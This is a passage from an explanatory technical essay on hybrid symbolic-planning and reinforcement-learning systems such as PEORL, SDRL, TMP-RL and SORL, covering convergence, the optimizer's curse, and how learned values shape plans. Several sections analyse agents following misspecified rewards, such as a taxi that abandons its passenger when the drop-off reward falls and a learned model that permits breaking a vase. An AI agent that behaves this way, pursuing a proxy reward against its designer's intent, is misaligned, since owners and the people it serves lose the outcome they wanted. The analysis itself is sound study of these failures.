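- Every fixed policy eventually settles into the same group of recurring states, wherever it starts. The technical term is "unichain".

Even a taxi that chooses single moves breaks the last condition, because a policy could keep it moving back and forth between two northern squares or two southern ones, depending on where it starts. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) covers a wider class of problems, in which the agent only needs some way to get from any recurring state to any other.

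Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, acknowledged that the 2021 argument that the values stay bounded was incorrect, and that an earlier study it built on had relied on an unproven claim. They closed the gap in a companion paper. They also showed that in the wider class of problems, many sets of values may solve the equations. The learned values approach this set of solutions and, under stricter conditions, converge to one of them, which can differ from run to run.

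None of these results gives the speed of learning. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, proved the first bounds on that speed for options. The average squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many rounds. Their method updates every option in every state in each round, which is possible in a simulator but not on a robot, because a robot can only be in one place at a time. Saha and colleagues leave partial updates and neural networks to future work.

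The proofs do not settle the question for PEORL. They assume one average for the whole task, but PEORL learns a gain value for each option. They also assume that the options stay the same, but PEORL's agent is still learning to perform them. Finally, PEORL conflicts with the condition of endless practice, because its planner saves effort by sending the agent only where a plan looks promising. Some options may therefore get only a few trials.

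Even a full proof would guarantee only the best choice among the available options. Wan and colleagues tested their method in a grid of four rooms where the goal was 16 steps from the start, so the best possible average was 1/16 of a point per step. An agent whose options led only to the doorways did poorly in the long run because the goal was not in a doorway. The agent did better when it could also make single moves. Saha and colleagues point out that the options, not the learning algorithm, determine whether the result is the best possible behaviour.

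### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose it compares 20 plans that are each worth 10 points, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The largest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations, or 5.6 points, so the chosen plan's estimate will average about 15.6 points even though the plan is worth 10.

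James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. It grows with the number of candidates: the winning estimate averages 11.7 with two plans and 17.5 with 100. In these cases the planner overestimates the plan it chooses but could not have chosen a better one, because every plan is equally good. The effect can also lead to a worse choice. If a plan worth 12 points is added to the 20, and the planner's estimate of it is exact, the planner will still choose one of the 10-point plans 99.7% of the time, because at least one of their estimates almost always exceeds 12.

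Errors in the gain values add up over a plan. If a plan has nine actions and each gain value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of 3. Plans often share actions, which makes their errors similar and distorts comparisons between them less. In PEORL's taxi task, actions always succeeded, so the only errors came from values that had not yet converged.

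On a robot, chance matters more, and PEORL's learning rate leaves some of its effect in the gain value. With β at 0.5, the latest run always has half the weight. Even after thousands of runs, the standard deviation of the gain value would be about 58% of that of a single run's reward, assuming that Φ no longer changes. A plain average over 100 runs would reduce it to 10%.

### Which mistakes the loop corrects

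The planner-learner loop partly corrects the curse because it runs the plan it has chosen. If that plan has an estimate of 15.6 but earns 10, the estimate falls by about half the gap per run with β at 0.5. The next-highest estimate among the 20 plans averages 14.2, so that plan soon has the highest estimate, the agent runs it, and its estimate falls too. The loop works through the overvalued plans one at a time and has to execute each of them.

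The loop has no similar way to correct undervalued plans. Suppose the agent has settled on a plan worth 10, while another plan worth 14 is estimated at 8 after a few unlucky runs. The planner does not choose the better plan, so the agent collects no new evidence and the estimate stays at 8. The agent may try that plan again only if it shares actions with plans the agent does run, if the quality bound falls below 8, or if the program explores at random. Khandelwal and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in their mail robot.

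As a result, the errors that remain after long practice are mostly underestimates. The final plan's score is fairly reliable because the agent has run that plan repeatedly, but the claim that no better plan exists is much less so.

In SDRL, an option can get a low value because its success rate has fallen. Lyu and colleagues trained SDRL on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs ladders, collects a key and opens a door. The meta-controller gave an option a reward of −100 if the agent had succeeded in fewer than 90% of its last 100 attempts. For the option of getting from the lower right ladder to the left of a rotating skull, the success rate reached 90% and then quickly dropped to zero, which Lyu and colleagues blame on the instability of the neural network. The planner dropped the option, and the final plan used another way to the key. The loss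 did no harm here, but in a task that required the option, the agent would have lost a skill it had recently had.

### Remedies and what they cost

One way to reduce the curse is to keep two estimates of every gain value, each learned from a different half of the runs. The planner chooses a plan with the first set and scores it with the second. A lucky run in the first half may still determine which plan is chosen, but it no longer inflates that plan's score. In the example with 20 equal plans, the chosen plan's score would average 10 instead of 15.6. However, because each estimate uses only half the data, its standard deviation rises from 3 to about 4.2, so the planner is more likely to choose a worse plan when the plans differ.

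Double Q-learning applies the same idea to the maximum in the Q-learning update. Lyu and colleagues used it for the controllers, which learn to perform the options. The meta-controller learned the gain values without it, so the planner's scores lacked this protection.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If plans in a task are usually worth about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation, an estimate of 15.6 should be lowered to 12.8, halfway to 10. To use these methods, the designer needs to know roughly what plans are worth before the agent has tried them, which is difficult in a new task.

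A planner can also rank plans by a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true value probably exceeds. Subtracting two standard deviations from 15.6 leaves 9.6, so the plan with a known value of 12 now ranks higher. The program would have to record how uncertain each gain value is, since PEORL's action model stores only the value.

This remedy conflicts with the way these systems explore, because a lower confidence bound gives untried actions a very low value, while PEORL gives them a high default. With the lower bound, the taxi would have stayed on the direct route and never found the bonus. A designer could use the high default during supervised practice or in simulation, then use the lower bound to select the plan that the system follows afterwards. Neither PEORL nor SDRL separates the two stages this way.

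### When the reward itself is wrong

More practice reduces estimation errors, but it cannot reveal that the designer has rewarded the wrong thing. In the earlier example, 20 plans are all worth 10 points to the owner. If the errors were in the reward function instead of the estimates, the best-looking plan would earn about 15.6 points every time the agent ran it, so running the plan would confirm its score instead of lowering it. Because the result would not vary, separate estimates would agree, and a lower confidence bound would hardly differ from the average.

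The reward in the Grid World experiment may encourage behavior its designer did not intend. Given the penalties, a planner with accurate gain values will send the agent into a 15-point bumper whenever that saves more than 14 ordinary moves, and into a 30-point bumper whenever it saves more than 29. This is correct if the designer wanted the agent to weigh bumps against distance. But if the designer wanted it never to hit a bumper when there is a way round, the reward is wrong, and the agent will follow it more consistently the better it learns.

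Similarly, every failed push on the door receives the same penalty, whether the force was 5 or 60, so the gain value for "push" cannot reflect the difference between a door that stays shut and a door that breaks.

A planner can make mistakes in the reward more harmful because it searches many combinations of actions for the highest score. The more plans the action model permits, the more likely the reward is to overrate one of them. PEORL's action model and required final state limit the search, but within those limits, learning makes the plan follow the reward more closely, including the parts the designer got wrong.

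## What changes when the skills are learned from images or on a robot?

In the taxi task and Grid World, the program had access to its exact state and kept its values in a table. SDRL applied PEORL's loop to a video game, which provides only images of the screen, and TMP-RL applied it to an office robot, which may need more than a minute for each attempt. In both, a gain value reflects more than the reward for a well-practised action. SDRL's values also depend on how well a neural network has learned the skill, and TMP-RL's start as estimates made from a map.

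### Planner, controllers and meta-controller

Lyu and colleagues built SDRL on the assumptions that a person can easily write a rough description of the high-level actions and that software can recognise the objects in an image.

The second assumption lets SDRL use a symbol-grounding function, which takes a symbolic state and an image and returns true if they match. For instance, the function can check whether the player's character has the key by testing whether a box drawn around the character overlaps a box drawn around the key. The designers supply this function in advance, and SDRL treats its output as correct, so a recognition error would affect every other part of the system.

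SDRL's loop follows PEORL's, except that the planner only has to meet the quality bound and doesn't have to reach a particular final state. An option can start in any image that matches the symbolic state before the action, and it ends when the image matches the state after the action. A controller tries to perform the option within a maximum number of moves. The meta-controller then calculates a reward for the option, based partly on the controller's record of success, and updates the gain value that the planner receives.

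The controllers use deep Q-learning. A table with an entry for every possible screen would be far too large, so a neural network estimates the Q-values from the image instead. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

[ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ]²

where x and x′ are the images before and after a move. This is the same error that ordinary Q-learning corrects one table entry at a time. The program stores its past moves and trains on them repeatedly, which lets it learn more from each attempt.

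The r in this formula is an intrinsic reward, which signals whether the controller has completed its option. In the video game, a controller received 1 point for reaching the end state and lost 1 point if the character died. (The formula printed in the SDRL paper contains the meta-controller's reward instead, but according to both the text and the algorithm, the controllers learn from the intrinsic one.) A controller therefore learns how to reach the key without learning the key's value. If the designers later changed that value, the plan might change, but the controller would not have to relearn the skill.

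### One number for skill and worth

The meta-controller learns instead from the extrinsic reward. Lyu and colleagues set this to −ψ, the fixed penalty that led the planner to drop the skull option, when the option's success rate over the last 100 episodes is below 90%. The reward is r(s, g) when the rate is 90% or above. This is the total reward from the environment while the agent carries out option g from state s, with later rewards discounted.

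The penalty keeps the planner from relying on skills that the agent doesn't have. But a low gain value can now mean either that the agent cannot yet do something or that doing it isn't worthwhile. Suppose ψ is 100 and a robot's option for going through a certain door has a value of −100. The robot may be bad at turning the handle, or it may open the door, fall down the stairs behind it and lose 100 points. The planner avoids the door in both cases. With a better gripper, the robot will start to use the door in the first case but not the second, and someone who sees only the action model cannot tell which case applies.

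SDRL's planner receives only the gain value, although the program also records success rates because it needs them to apply the rule. An operator could read both numbers, and a designer could pass both to the planner.

The threshold also makes the plan sensitive to small changes in skill. An option whose normal reward is −10 gets −100 with 89 successes in 100 episodes and −10 with 90. Above the threshold, differences in reliability may disappear. If the normal reward is a fixed number, an option that works 90% of the time scores the same as one that never fails. A plan of seven options, each with an independent 90% chance of success, would succeed less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%).

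Another difficulty is that every option starts with a success rate near zero. The printed algorithm applies the rule after every attempt, so it would penalise an option from its first failure, and the planner might drop the option long before the agent had practised it enough. Lyu and colleagues call an option unlearnable if its success rate stays below 90% after training, which suggests that their program delayed the penalty, though they do not say for how long.

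### *Montezuma's Revenge*

In the first room of this game, the character earns 100 points for getting the key and another 300 for opening the door. A perfect run takes more than 200 moves, including a long series before the character earns any points. A standard deep Q-network, which has no plan to follow, often scores zero.

The action model for this room has six locations: the middle platform, the right door, the spot to the left of a rotating skull, the lower left ladder, the lower right ladder and the key. Its only action is to move to a location, and its only explicit prohibition is that the character cannot go to the key after getting it. The printed code does not specify which locations connect. It also contains nothing about the skull or dying, so the agent had to learn about these dangers by losing lives.

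From this model, the program formed 13 options:

| No. | From | To | Key in hand? | Learned? | In final plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle platform | lower right ladder | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | lower right ladder | lower left ladder | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | lower left ladder | key | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | key | lower left ladder | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | lower left ladder | lower right ladder | either | yes | yes |
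| 6 | lower right ladder | middle platform | either | yes | yes |
| 7 | middle platform | right door | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | lower right ladder | left of skull | either | yes, then lost | no |
| 9 | left of skull | key | either | yes | no |
| 10 | middle platform | right door | no | yes | no |
| 11 | lower right ladder | key | either | no | no |
| 12 | key | lower right ladder | yes | no | no |
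| 13 | lower right ladder | right door | yes | no | no |

Over ten runs, the agent first found a plan to collect the key after about 500,000 samples, and after about 1.5 million it settled on a plan that scored the full 400 points. The controllers did not learn the options in the order of the plan. For example, they learned early how to get from the lower right ladder back to the middle platform, the second-to-last step. Once the agent had this skill, the planner could use it wherever it fitted.

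For comparison, Lyu and colleagues ran hDQN, a 2016 system in which one network chooses an object to go to and another learns how to get there. After about 2.5 million samples it still did not reach 400 points reliably, and its results varied more than SDRL's. This is good evidence that SDRL as a whole learns faster, but the two systems differed in several ways. SDRL had a hand-written action model, and its options were narrower, since each had a fixed starting state as well as an end. Lyu and colleagues attribute part of SDRL's lower variation to these easier options. They did not run SDRL with the feedback to the planner switched off, so the experiment does not show how much revising the plans contributed.

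### Why the agent took the long way

The table contains a shorter plan than the one SDRL chose, with four options instead of seven. The character could climb down to the lower right ladder, go directly to the key, return directly to the ladder and then go to the right door (options 1, 11, 12 and 13). The scoring favoured short plans, but the controllers never learned the last three options, so the penalty ruled them out.

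Someone who knew the action model and the points in the game would therefore have predicted the wrong plan. They would also have needed to know what the neural networks would fail to learn, which is hard to foresee. Even a record of past success may not be enough, because the agent mastered the option for reaching the left of the skull and then lost it. With that option, the agent could have collected the key by another route of the same length as the final plan (1, 8, 9, 4, 5, 6 and 7). Which route it ended up with depended on how stable one network's training was.

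The score of the final plan is harder to reconstruct than it should be. Lyu and colleagues set ψ to 100 and gave each learned option a reward of −10 "to encourage shorter plan". They also state that options 3 and 7 receive 100 and 300 points from the game and that the others receive nothing. The paper leaves unclear how these rewards combine. There are three ways to read it:

- The −10 replaces the game's points. The final plan then earns −70 in total, and any single learned option would beat it with −10. The agent would have no reason to fetch the key.
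- The program adds −10 to the game's points for every option. The final plan earns 400 − 70 = 330.
- The −10 applies only where the game pays nothing. The final plan earns 400 − 50 = 350.

The result rules out the first reading, unless the program contained something the paper does not mention. Under either of the other readings, the four-option plan would have earned 30 points more than the final plan.

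The printed model also gives every untried move a default value of 10, far below the huge number in PEORL's general description. This is still optimistic, because a learned move without game points is worth −10 at best. Under the second reading, a plan that ends at the key earns 100 − 30 = 70. Adding one untried move raises the estimate to 80, which beats the bound, so the planner can choose a plan that continues past the key.

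### What a readable plan leaves out

Lyu and colleagues treat interpretability as hard to measure. As evidence for it, they offer the success curve of each named option, which shows which skills the agent is learning and which it has given up. They report no test of whether people understood or predicted the agent's behaviour better. *TDM* (2021), a later framework for joint decisions by people and robots, rests on a similar idea. It combines symbolic planning with learning on the grounds that people cannot reasonably trust a system they do not understand.

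The names in a plan describe only where each option starts and ends, and the neural network chooses the moves in between. This matters more in SDRL than in PEORL's taxi task, where a step in the plan was usually a single move. SDRL's final plan has seven options for more than 200 moves, or roughly 30 moves per option. The action model places no constraints on those moves, so the only incentive for safe behaviour is a one-point penalty when the character dies.

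The guarantee that no reward can make an invalid plan valid still holds in SDRL, but it covers less of what the agent does. A designer could extend it by describing more intermediate locations, which would make each option shorter, but that would take more work and more reliable image recognition. Lyu and colleagues argue instead for a coarse description, because it is easier to write and leaves the agent more room to adapt.

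### Checking a route before driving it

At one second per sample, a robot would need more than 17 days without a break to collect SDRL's 1.5 million samples. Failures in a game are harmless, but some of the robot's mistakes would damage it or hurt somebody. Jiang and colleagues make this objection to learning by trial and error on real robots. They point out that such robots usually have a map and a motion planner, a program that computes a collision-free path from one position to another. A robot can therefore estimate how good a plan is before it moves.

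TMP-RL uses this idea in two nested loops. The inner loop works as follows:

1. The symbolic planner proposes a plan that reaches the designer's goal and beats the quality bound.
2. The motion planner computes a path for each step that involves driving.
3. The learner treats the negative of the path's length as a reward and updates the step's gain value.
4. The planner looks for a better plan with the new values, and the loop repeats until it finds none.

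All of this happens while the robot stands still. In the outer loop, the robot carries out the resulting plan, and the learner updates the same gain values from the actual reward. Then the inner loop starts again. The motion planner provides good first estimates, and the learner corrects them from experience to account for things not on the map, such as crowded corridors or sunlight that interferes with the sensors.

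TMP-RL keeps PEORL's fixed goal but gives a step a reward of minus infinity if the motion planner finds no collision-free path for it. No plan with that step can then meet the quality bound, so a learned value can exclude a plan that the action model permits, though it still cannot add an invalid one. Under the rule as printed, the step's value would stay at minus infinity because the learner averages new rewards with old values. The robot would therefore never use that path again, even after somebody had cleared it.

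### Three doors

The main test was the three-door task in which PEORL had tried many slow routes. Jiang and colleagues compared TMP-RL with PEORL and with PETLON, an earlier program that plans with a motion planner but does not learn from driving. Three plans were serious candidates:

| Plan | Actions | Doors to open | Length of route | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top door | 3 | 1 | 60.8 | 80.6 |
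| bottom door | 3 | 1 | 53.1 | 116.6 |
| through three doors | 9 | 3 | 45.5 | 126.9 |

A planner that counts actions cannot choose between the top door and the bottom door. A motion planner chooses the route through three doors because it is the shortest. The system can learn only from experience that the top door is the quickest way in, because the bottom door takes 60 seconds to open instead of 20.

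PETLON took the route through three doors in every episode and lost about 46 seconds each time. Both learning programs ended up choosing the top door, but TMP-RL did so much sooner, improving steadily after the first two episodes.

The published settings explain the difference. TMP-RL started with an assumed penalty of 3 points for opening a door. Adding this to the length of each route gives estimates of 54.5 for the route through three doors, 56.1 for the bottom door and 63.8 for the top door. If, for simplicity, one trip replaces an estimate with the true time, the robot would try the routes in that order and reach the best one in the third episode. After that, it would only try a route with an estimate below 80.6, which excludes any long drive across the building. PEORL instead counted any untried drive as a loss of 1 point, whatever the distance, so an untried trip to the far side of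 the map carried almost no penalty.

This helps an observer. Anyone with the map and the current gain values can work out which routes TMP-RL might still try. That list is fairly short, whereas PEORL's contained almost every valid plan.

### Metres, seconds and old estimates

TMP-RL stores distances and times in the same gain values. This did no harm in the experiment because the robot covered about one unit of distance per second. The top-door route is 60.8 units long and took 60.6 seconds, not counting the 20 seconds for the door. A robot that drove twice as fast would need about 30 seconds for the same route, but the motion planner would still estimate 61. Such estimates would be too pessimistic, and the robot might never try the quickest route. A designer can avoid this by dividing each distance by the robot's top speed.

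The nested loops create another possible problem, which Jiang and colleagues do not discuss. According to the printed algorithm, the inner loop updates a driving step from the map every time it examines a plan with that step, even if the robot has already measured how long the drive takes. Suppose a corridor is 20 units long but so crowded that the robot needs 60 seconds to cross it, and the step's gain value has settled at −60. If the learner gives each new result a weight of one half, and we ignore the other terms in the update, one update from the map would move the value to −40 and a second would move it to −30. The value would gradually return to the map's estimate of −20, even though the robot had not driven there again.

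The three-door experiment could not reveal this, because the surprises that hurt performance were at the doors, and the inner loop skips any step the motion planner cannot work out. Builders could prevent the problem by using the map only for drives the robot has never made.

### Moving to a new task

In a second experiment, the robot had to reach the same room from three different starting positions. It spent 15 episodes on the first and kept its gain values when it moved on to the others. Across 40 runs, Jiang and colleagues found that it learned the later tasks faster and with less variation than a robot that started them from scratch.

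This is useful in an office, where a robot may bring mail to a room in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. It also means that the robot's plan for the coffee depends on what happened during the mail delivery. Two identical robots with the same goal and starting point may take different routes because their earlier errands differed.

### How much of this happened on a real robot?

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2019) state in *Task-Motion Planning with Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Mobile Service Robots*, the conference version of the work, that they tested TMP-RL on a BWIBot, a real service robot at the University of Texas at Austin. Their evidence is a video. All the published times and learning curves, and the comparison with PEORL and PETLON, come from the simulator. The video can show that the program runs on the robot, but not how quickly a real robot learns or how often its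 plans go wrong.

Jiang and colleagues explained in 2018 that they used a simulator because real experience is hard to collect. By their own figures, even at 80.6 seconds per trip, 50 runs of 40 episodes would keep a robot driving for almost 45 hours for just one of the three programs.

The simulator also simplified getting through doors, the part of the task that mattered most. The real robot cannot open doors, so it asks somebody nearby for help, aloud or on its screen, and waits. In the simulation, a door was a red obstacle that disappeared after a random time with a fixed average. How fast real people respond depends on the place and the hour, so a value learned in the morning could be wrong by lunchtime. The reward also counted only the robot's time, so the planner would choose a route through three doors, interrupting up to three people, even if it saved only a second.

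In *Planning and Reinforcement Learning for General-Purpose Service Robots* (2021), Jiang discusses the system under a new name, TMP-CL, where CL stands for cost learning, and writes that it learns action costs but ignores unexpected outcomes. If a robot asks for help and the door stays shut, the system can record that the attempt took a long time, but it cannot easily change the line in its action model that says the door is now open, because a person wrote that line.

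As a remedy, Jiang proposed letting a reinforcement learner choose the robot's actions. The planner would only give the learner extra reward for promising moves, a technique called reward shaping. This would help when the action model is wrong. It would also remove a guarantee that every system so far has had, though the proposal does not discuss this. PEORL and TMP-RL can only execute plans that the action model permits, but a learner rewarded for following the plan may still leave it if something else brings more reward.

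### Letting people correct the learner

PACMAN, a planner-actor-critic architecture for human-centred learning, also gives the learner more influence but keeps the designer's goal and action model. *A Joint Planning and Learning Framework for Human-Aided Decision-Making* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gain values and the quality bound with a policy that gives each action a probability in each state. The program draws actions at random with these probabilities, and the solver may build its plan only from the actions drawn. If they do not lead to the goal, the program draws more. After each action, the learner normally compares the result with its prediction and makes the action more or less likely. If a person gives feedback, the learner uses that in place of the comparison. Because the draws are random, even someone who knows the whole policy can only say how likely each plan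 is.

PACMAN learned quickly in two small grid tasks, even with feedback that was missing half the time, reversed 30% of the time, or wrong. In one task, the feedback encouraged the agent to enter dangerous squares that each carried a 10-point penalty. *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this did not affect the agent's performance. It is not clear why, because under the paper's algorithm constant feedback would completely replace the reward when the policy is updated. In the other task, a passenger gave a taxi the wrong location. The taxi could not follow this advice because, as the paper points out, the action model allows a pick-up only where the passenger actually is. For the same reason, the taxi could not follow good advice if the action model were wrong, and someone would have to rewrite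 the model.

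## What happens when learned value also sets the goal?

SDRL drops PEORL's required final state and keeps only the quality bound. With A for the required final state and Π for the plan the agent has just executed, the two goals are:

PEORL: A holds at the end, and quality > quality(Π)

SDRL: quality > quality(Π)

Lyu and colleagues call SDRL's version an intrinsic goal. They borrow the term from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for the satisfaction it gives rather than for a separate result. The name is a little misleading, because the scores come from rewards that the designers wrote, and the system sets only the target it has to beat.

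Before the first run, that target is "quality > 0". Untried actions have a high default value, so under a literal reading, a single move in any direction is an acceptable plan. The taxi has to learn from reward that picking up the passenger is worthwhile, whereas PEORL's first plan includes a delivery.

Lyu and colleagues accept this slower start because a fixed goal limits the agent to plans that reach it, so the agent will never discover a different ending that yields more reward. They consider the intrinsic goal better suited to problems in which reward drives behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, nobody had to write "the door is open" as a goal because the 300 points for opening the door were enough.

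### Ten taxi tasks

To see what difference the goal makes, Lyu and colleagues gave the taxi ten tasks in a row, each lasting 2,000 episodes. The taxi always started at (0,4). A drop-off earned 50 points in the first task and 5 points less in each task after that, down to 5 in the tenth. The taxi still lost 1 point for each move. It could also collect a coupon at (4,4), worth 10 points, but only once.

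The taxi gets the coupon's reward immediately, so it can take the coupon and ignore the passenger. In PEORL's own taxi test, Yang and colleagues gave the bonus only when the taxi delivered the passenger.

Lyu and colleagues compared SDRL with PEORL and with a learner that uses a successor representation, which stores predictions of which states the learner will visit separately from the rewards in those states. This separation should help when only the rewards change. For this test, SDRL and PEORL both kept their values in tables and differed only in the intrinsic goal.

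SDRL learned more slowly than the other two programs in the first task, but just as fast as them from the second task on. Up to the seventh task, SDRL and PEORL both collected the coupon and then delivered the passenger. The third program delivered the passenger but never picked up the coupon, so it earned the least.

From the eighth task on, when a drop-off earned 15 points, SDRL collected the coupon and did not deliver the passenger. PEORL kept delivering the passenger, and the third program didn't change its behaviour either. These results are averages over ten runs.

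### The arithmetic of the switch

Both competing plans include the coupon, so its 10 points don't affect the choice between them. The choice depends on whether the drop-off reward exceeds the penalty for the extra driving. Delivering was worthwhile at 20 points but not at 15, so, leaving ties aside, the penalty must have been between 16 and 19 points.

Lyu and colleagues do not state the lengths of the routes. Suppose that the coupon is 4 moves from the start and that a delivery adds 17 points of cost. The two plans then earn:

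| Task | Drop-off reward | Coupon, then delivery | Coupon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 | 6 |
| 7 | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | −1 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | −6 | 6 |

In task 7, the taxi's last plan scored 9, and the quality bound excluded the coupon-only plan. After the reward fell, a few more trips brought the score of the delivery plan down to about 4. The bound fell with it, and a plan worth 6 was now good enough. (The printed loop ends when the planner finds no better plan, so the program must have restarted the loop or kept it running when the reward changed. Lyu and colleagues do not say which.)

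PEORL's gain values fell in the same way, but the coupon-only plan never qualified because it did not end with a delivery. By task 10, PEORL was losing points on every trip.

The margin at the switch was small. In task 8, the taxi abandoned its passenger for a gain of between 1 and 4 points.

The experiment is good evidence that the goal caused the difference, because Lyu and colleagues changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence of how often the plan would switch elsewhere, because they used one small map and lowered the reward until the best plan changed.

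### Adaptation or abandonment?

Lyu and colleagues present the result as a success. Their agent adapted to the changed rewards and found the new best plan, while PEORL's fixed goal kept PEORL making deliveries even though they lost reward. One could also say that the taxi stopped doing its job. Both descriptions fit the taxi's behaviour, so which is right depends on what the designer intended.

The most important fact is what the drop-off reward stood for. If it was a fare, the taxi did what a sensible firm does when a fare no longer covers the cost of the trip. But a designer may choose 50 points simply because that is enough to teach a taxi to deliver people, and then a lower number does not mean the delivery matters less.

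The reason the reward fell also matters. An owner who cuts the price on purpose may want the taxi to respond, but wouldn't want it to respond to a faulty meter that reports 15 points instead of 50. SDRL would react the same way in both cases.

The taxi loses no reward by leaving a passenger at the kerb, so if the owner cares how long the passenger waits, the reward is incomplete.

"Adaptation" is a fair description of the system's behavior in the experiment, because Lyu and colleagues lowered the reward deliberately and their stated aim was the largest total reward. A company that bought the system to transport people would probably call the same behavior abandonment.

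PEORL lets the designer specify the required final state directly, while in SDRL the designer has to express it through the reward. In task 10, a delivery loses 11 to 14 points overall, so a 15-point penalty for ending a trip without one would keep the taxi making deliveries. On a larger map, where the extra driving takes off 60 points, the same penalty would be too small. PEORL's goal works on both maps without this calculation.

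Paying the coupon only on delivery, as in PEORL's earlier test, would not solve the problem either. With the numbers in the table, the taxi would still deliver in task 8, because it would earn 4 points rather than none. From task 9 on, it would do best to stay where it was.

The fixed goal has a drawback too. If the owner wants the taxi to stop making unprofitable trips, somebody has to notice the losses and rewrite PEORL's goal. With SDRL, a change in reward is enough to stop them, whether or not anyone intended it to change the task.

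### Learning the action model as well

SDRL's designers still wrote the action model by hand. SORL (Symbolic Options for Reinforcement Learning) learns the action model too, because action models are often difficult to write, especially for complicated environments. Mu Jin and colleagues introduced SORL, and *Creativity of AI* (Zhuo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes it in more detail and extends it.

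People still supply a list of propositions, which are fluents that are either true or false, and the symbol grounding that reads them from the screen. For the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the list contains four locations and the key. SORL builds the rest as follows:

1. At first, the agent has a single option, which makes random moves until a proposition changes.
2. The program records the symbolic states before and after the change, and the reward collected in between.
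3. Each new pair of states becomes an action. Its preconditions describe the whole symbolic state before the change, and its effects are the differences between the two states.
4. The planner looks for a plan that scores higher than the reward collected by the last episode's plan.
5. The agent executes the plan and spends the rest of the episode making random moves, which may reveal more actions.

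For example, once the character has picked up the key, the model contains an action that requires "at left ladder" and "key exists", makes "key exists" false, and adds 100 points.

SORL doesn't use R-learning. The value of action i is a plain average plus an exploration bonus:

ρᵢ = average reward for action i + c (1 − success rate of action i)

The bonus applies only while the agent is exploring that action. If the constant c is 100, an action that has never succeeded gets a bonus of 100, and one that succeeds 80% of the time gets 20. The agent explores its actions roughly in the order it found them and moves on when an action's success rate passes a threshold, which Zhuo and colleagues set at 95% for the game.

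SDRL penalises unreliable skills, whereas SORL gives them a bonus so that the agent practises them. The bonus raises a plan's estimated score but not the reward the plan collects. With c again at 100, a plan that earned 100 points and contains an action with a 60% success rate would have an estimate of 140. Because this estimate exceeds the plan's last result, the agent can run the plan again.

The plain average also makes SORL slow to adjust when rewards change. If a drop-off was worth 20 points the first 2,000 times and 15 points after that, the average would take another 2,000 drop-offs to fall to 17.5.

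### Possible is not the same as permitted

SORL has none of the designer-written laws that limit the plans of PEORL and SDRL. Its model records what has happened, so the planner can use anything that has happened even once. Suppose "the vase is broken" is one of the propositions, and a robot moving at random knocks the vase over and breaks it. The model now contains an action for breaking the vase, and the planner will use it if that raises the score.

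The agent also has to make mistakes that a written model would have prevented. A SORL taxi would randomly attempt pickups on empty squares. These attempts change no proposition, so they would not become actions in the model, but the taxi would still lose 10 points each time.

Zhuo and colleagues do not discuss this loss of protection. They count the changing goal as an advantage over an earlier system that learned part of its model but kept the designer's goal, and they call the agent's ability to keep producing new models "creativity." The designer keeps some control by choosing the propositions, because the planner cannot reason about anything they leave out.

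### What SORL achieved

In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, SORL reached the full 400 points after about 700,000 samples, while SDRL and hDQN each needed more than 1.5 million. SORL took more than 300,000 steps just to pick up the key, because its random moves first led it to options near the starting point, including some that the best plan didn't need.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher speed to reusing options. Actions with the same effect share one option, so the agent learns to walk from the right ladder to the middle ladder once and can then do it with or without the key. The agent needed only seven options for the 11 actions it learned. They say SDRL has a separate option for every action, but five of the 13 options on SDRL's published list already worked both with and without the key. The two systems also used different sets of locations, so reuse may explain only part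 of the difference in speed.

The other test was Office World, a grid in which the agent delivers coffee, mail or both to an office. SORL earned rewards sooner than hDQN. When SORL started the combined task with the options from the two simpler tasks, it needed about half as many samples as when it started without them. SORL again had no written goal, and the agent delivered the coffee because doing so earned 100 points.

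The extended system, SORL-HTN, also learns a hierarchical task network, a set of methods for breaking a large task into smaller ones. Its printed algorithm takes a list of tasks as input and adds a reward when the agent completes one, so the designer again sets part of the goal. Zhuo and colleagues write that SORL-HTN does much better than SORL in large environments, but they report no separate experimental results for it.

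### Adding rules in ordinary language

*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-SOARL, which lets people restrict a system of this kind without writing an action model. LLM-SOARL keeps SORL's loop and its goal of beating the last plan, and adds a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, for two jobs.

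The first use of the language model is to label skills. When an option takes the agent from having coffee to having delivered it, the language model labels the option "act(coffee, office)". If the library already holds a reliable skill with that label, the agent reuses it instead of learning a new one. In Office World, LLM-SOARL learned new tasks faster than SORL. The example from *Montezuma's Revenge* is less impressive. The language model gives the same label to the walk from the right ladder to the middle ladder with and without the key, but SORL had already matched these two walks by comparing their effects.

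The second job is to turn a user's instruction into a rule:

1. The user writes, for instance, that the agent should not bump into plants or printers.
2. The language model extracts the forbidden things, "plant" and "printer".
3. The program looks up the propositions that mention them and puts these on a forbidden list.
4. After every move, it checks whether any proposition on the list has become true.
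5. If one has, the agent receives a penalty instead of its normal reward, and the episode ends.

A reward machine carries out the last step. The machine is a small set of states and transitions that determines the reward from what has happened so far. Here it needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "rule broken".

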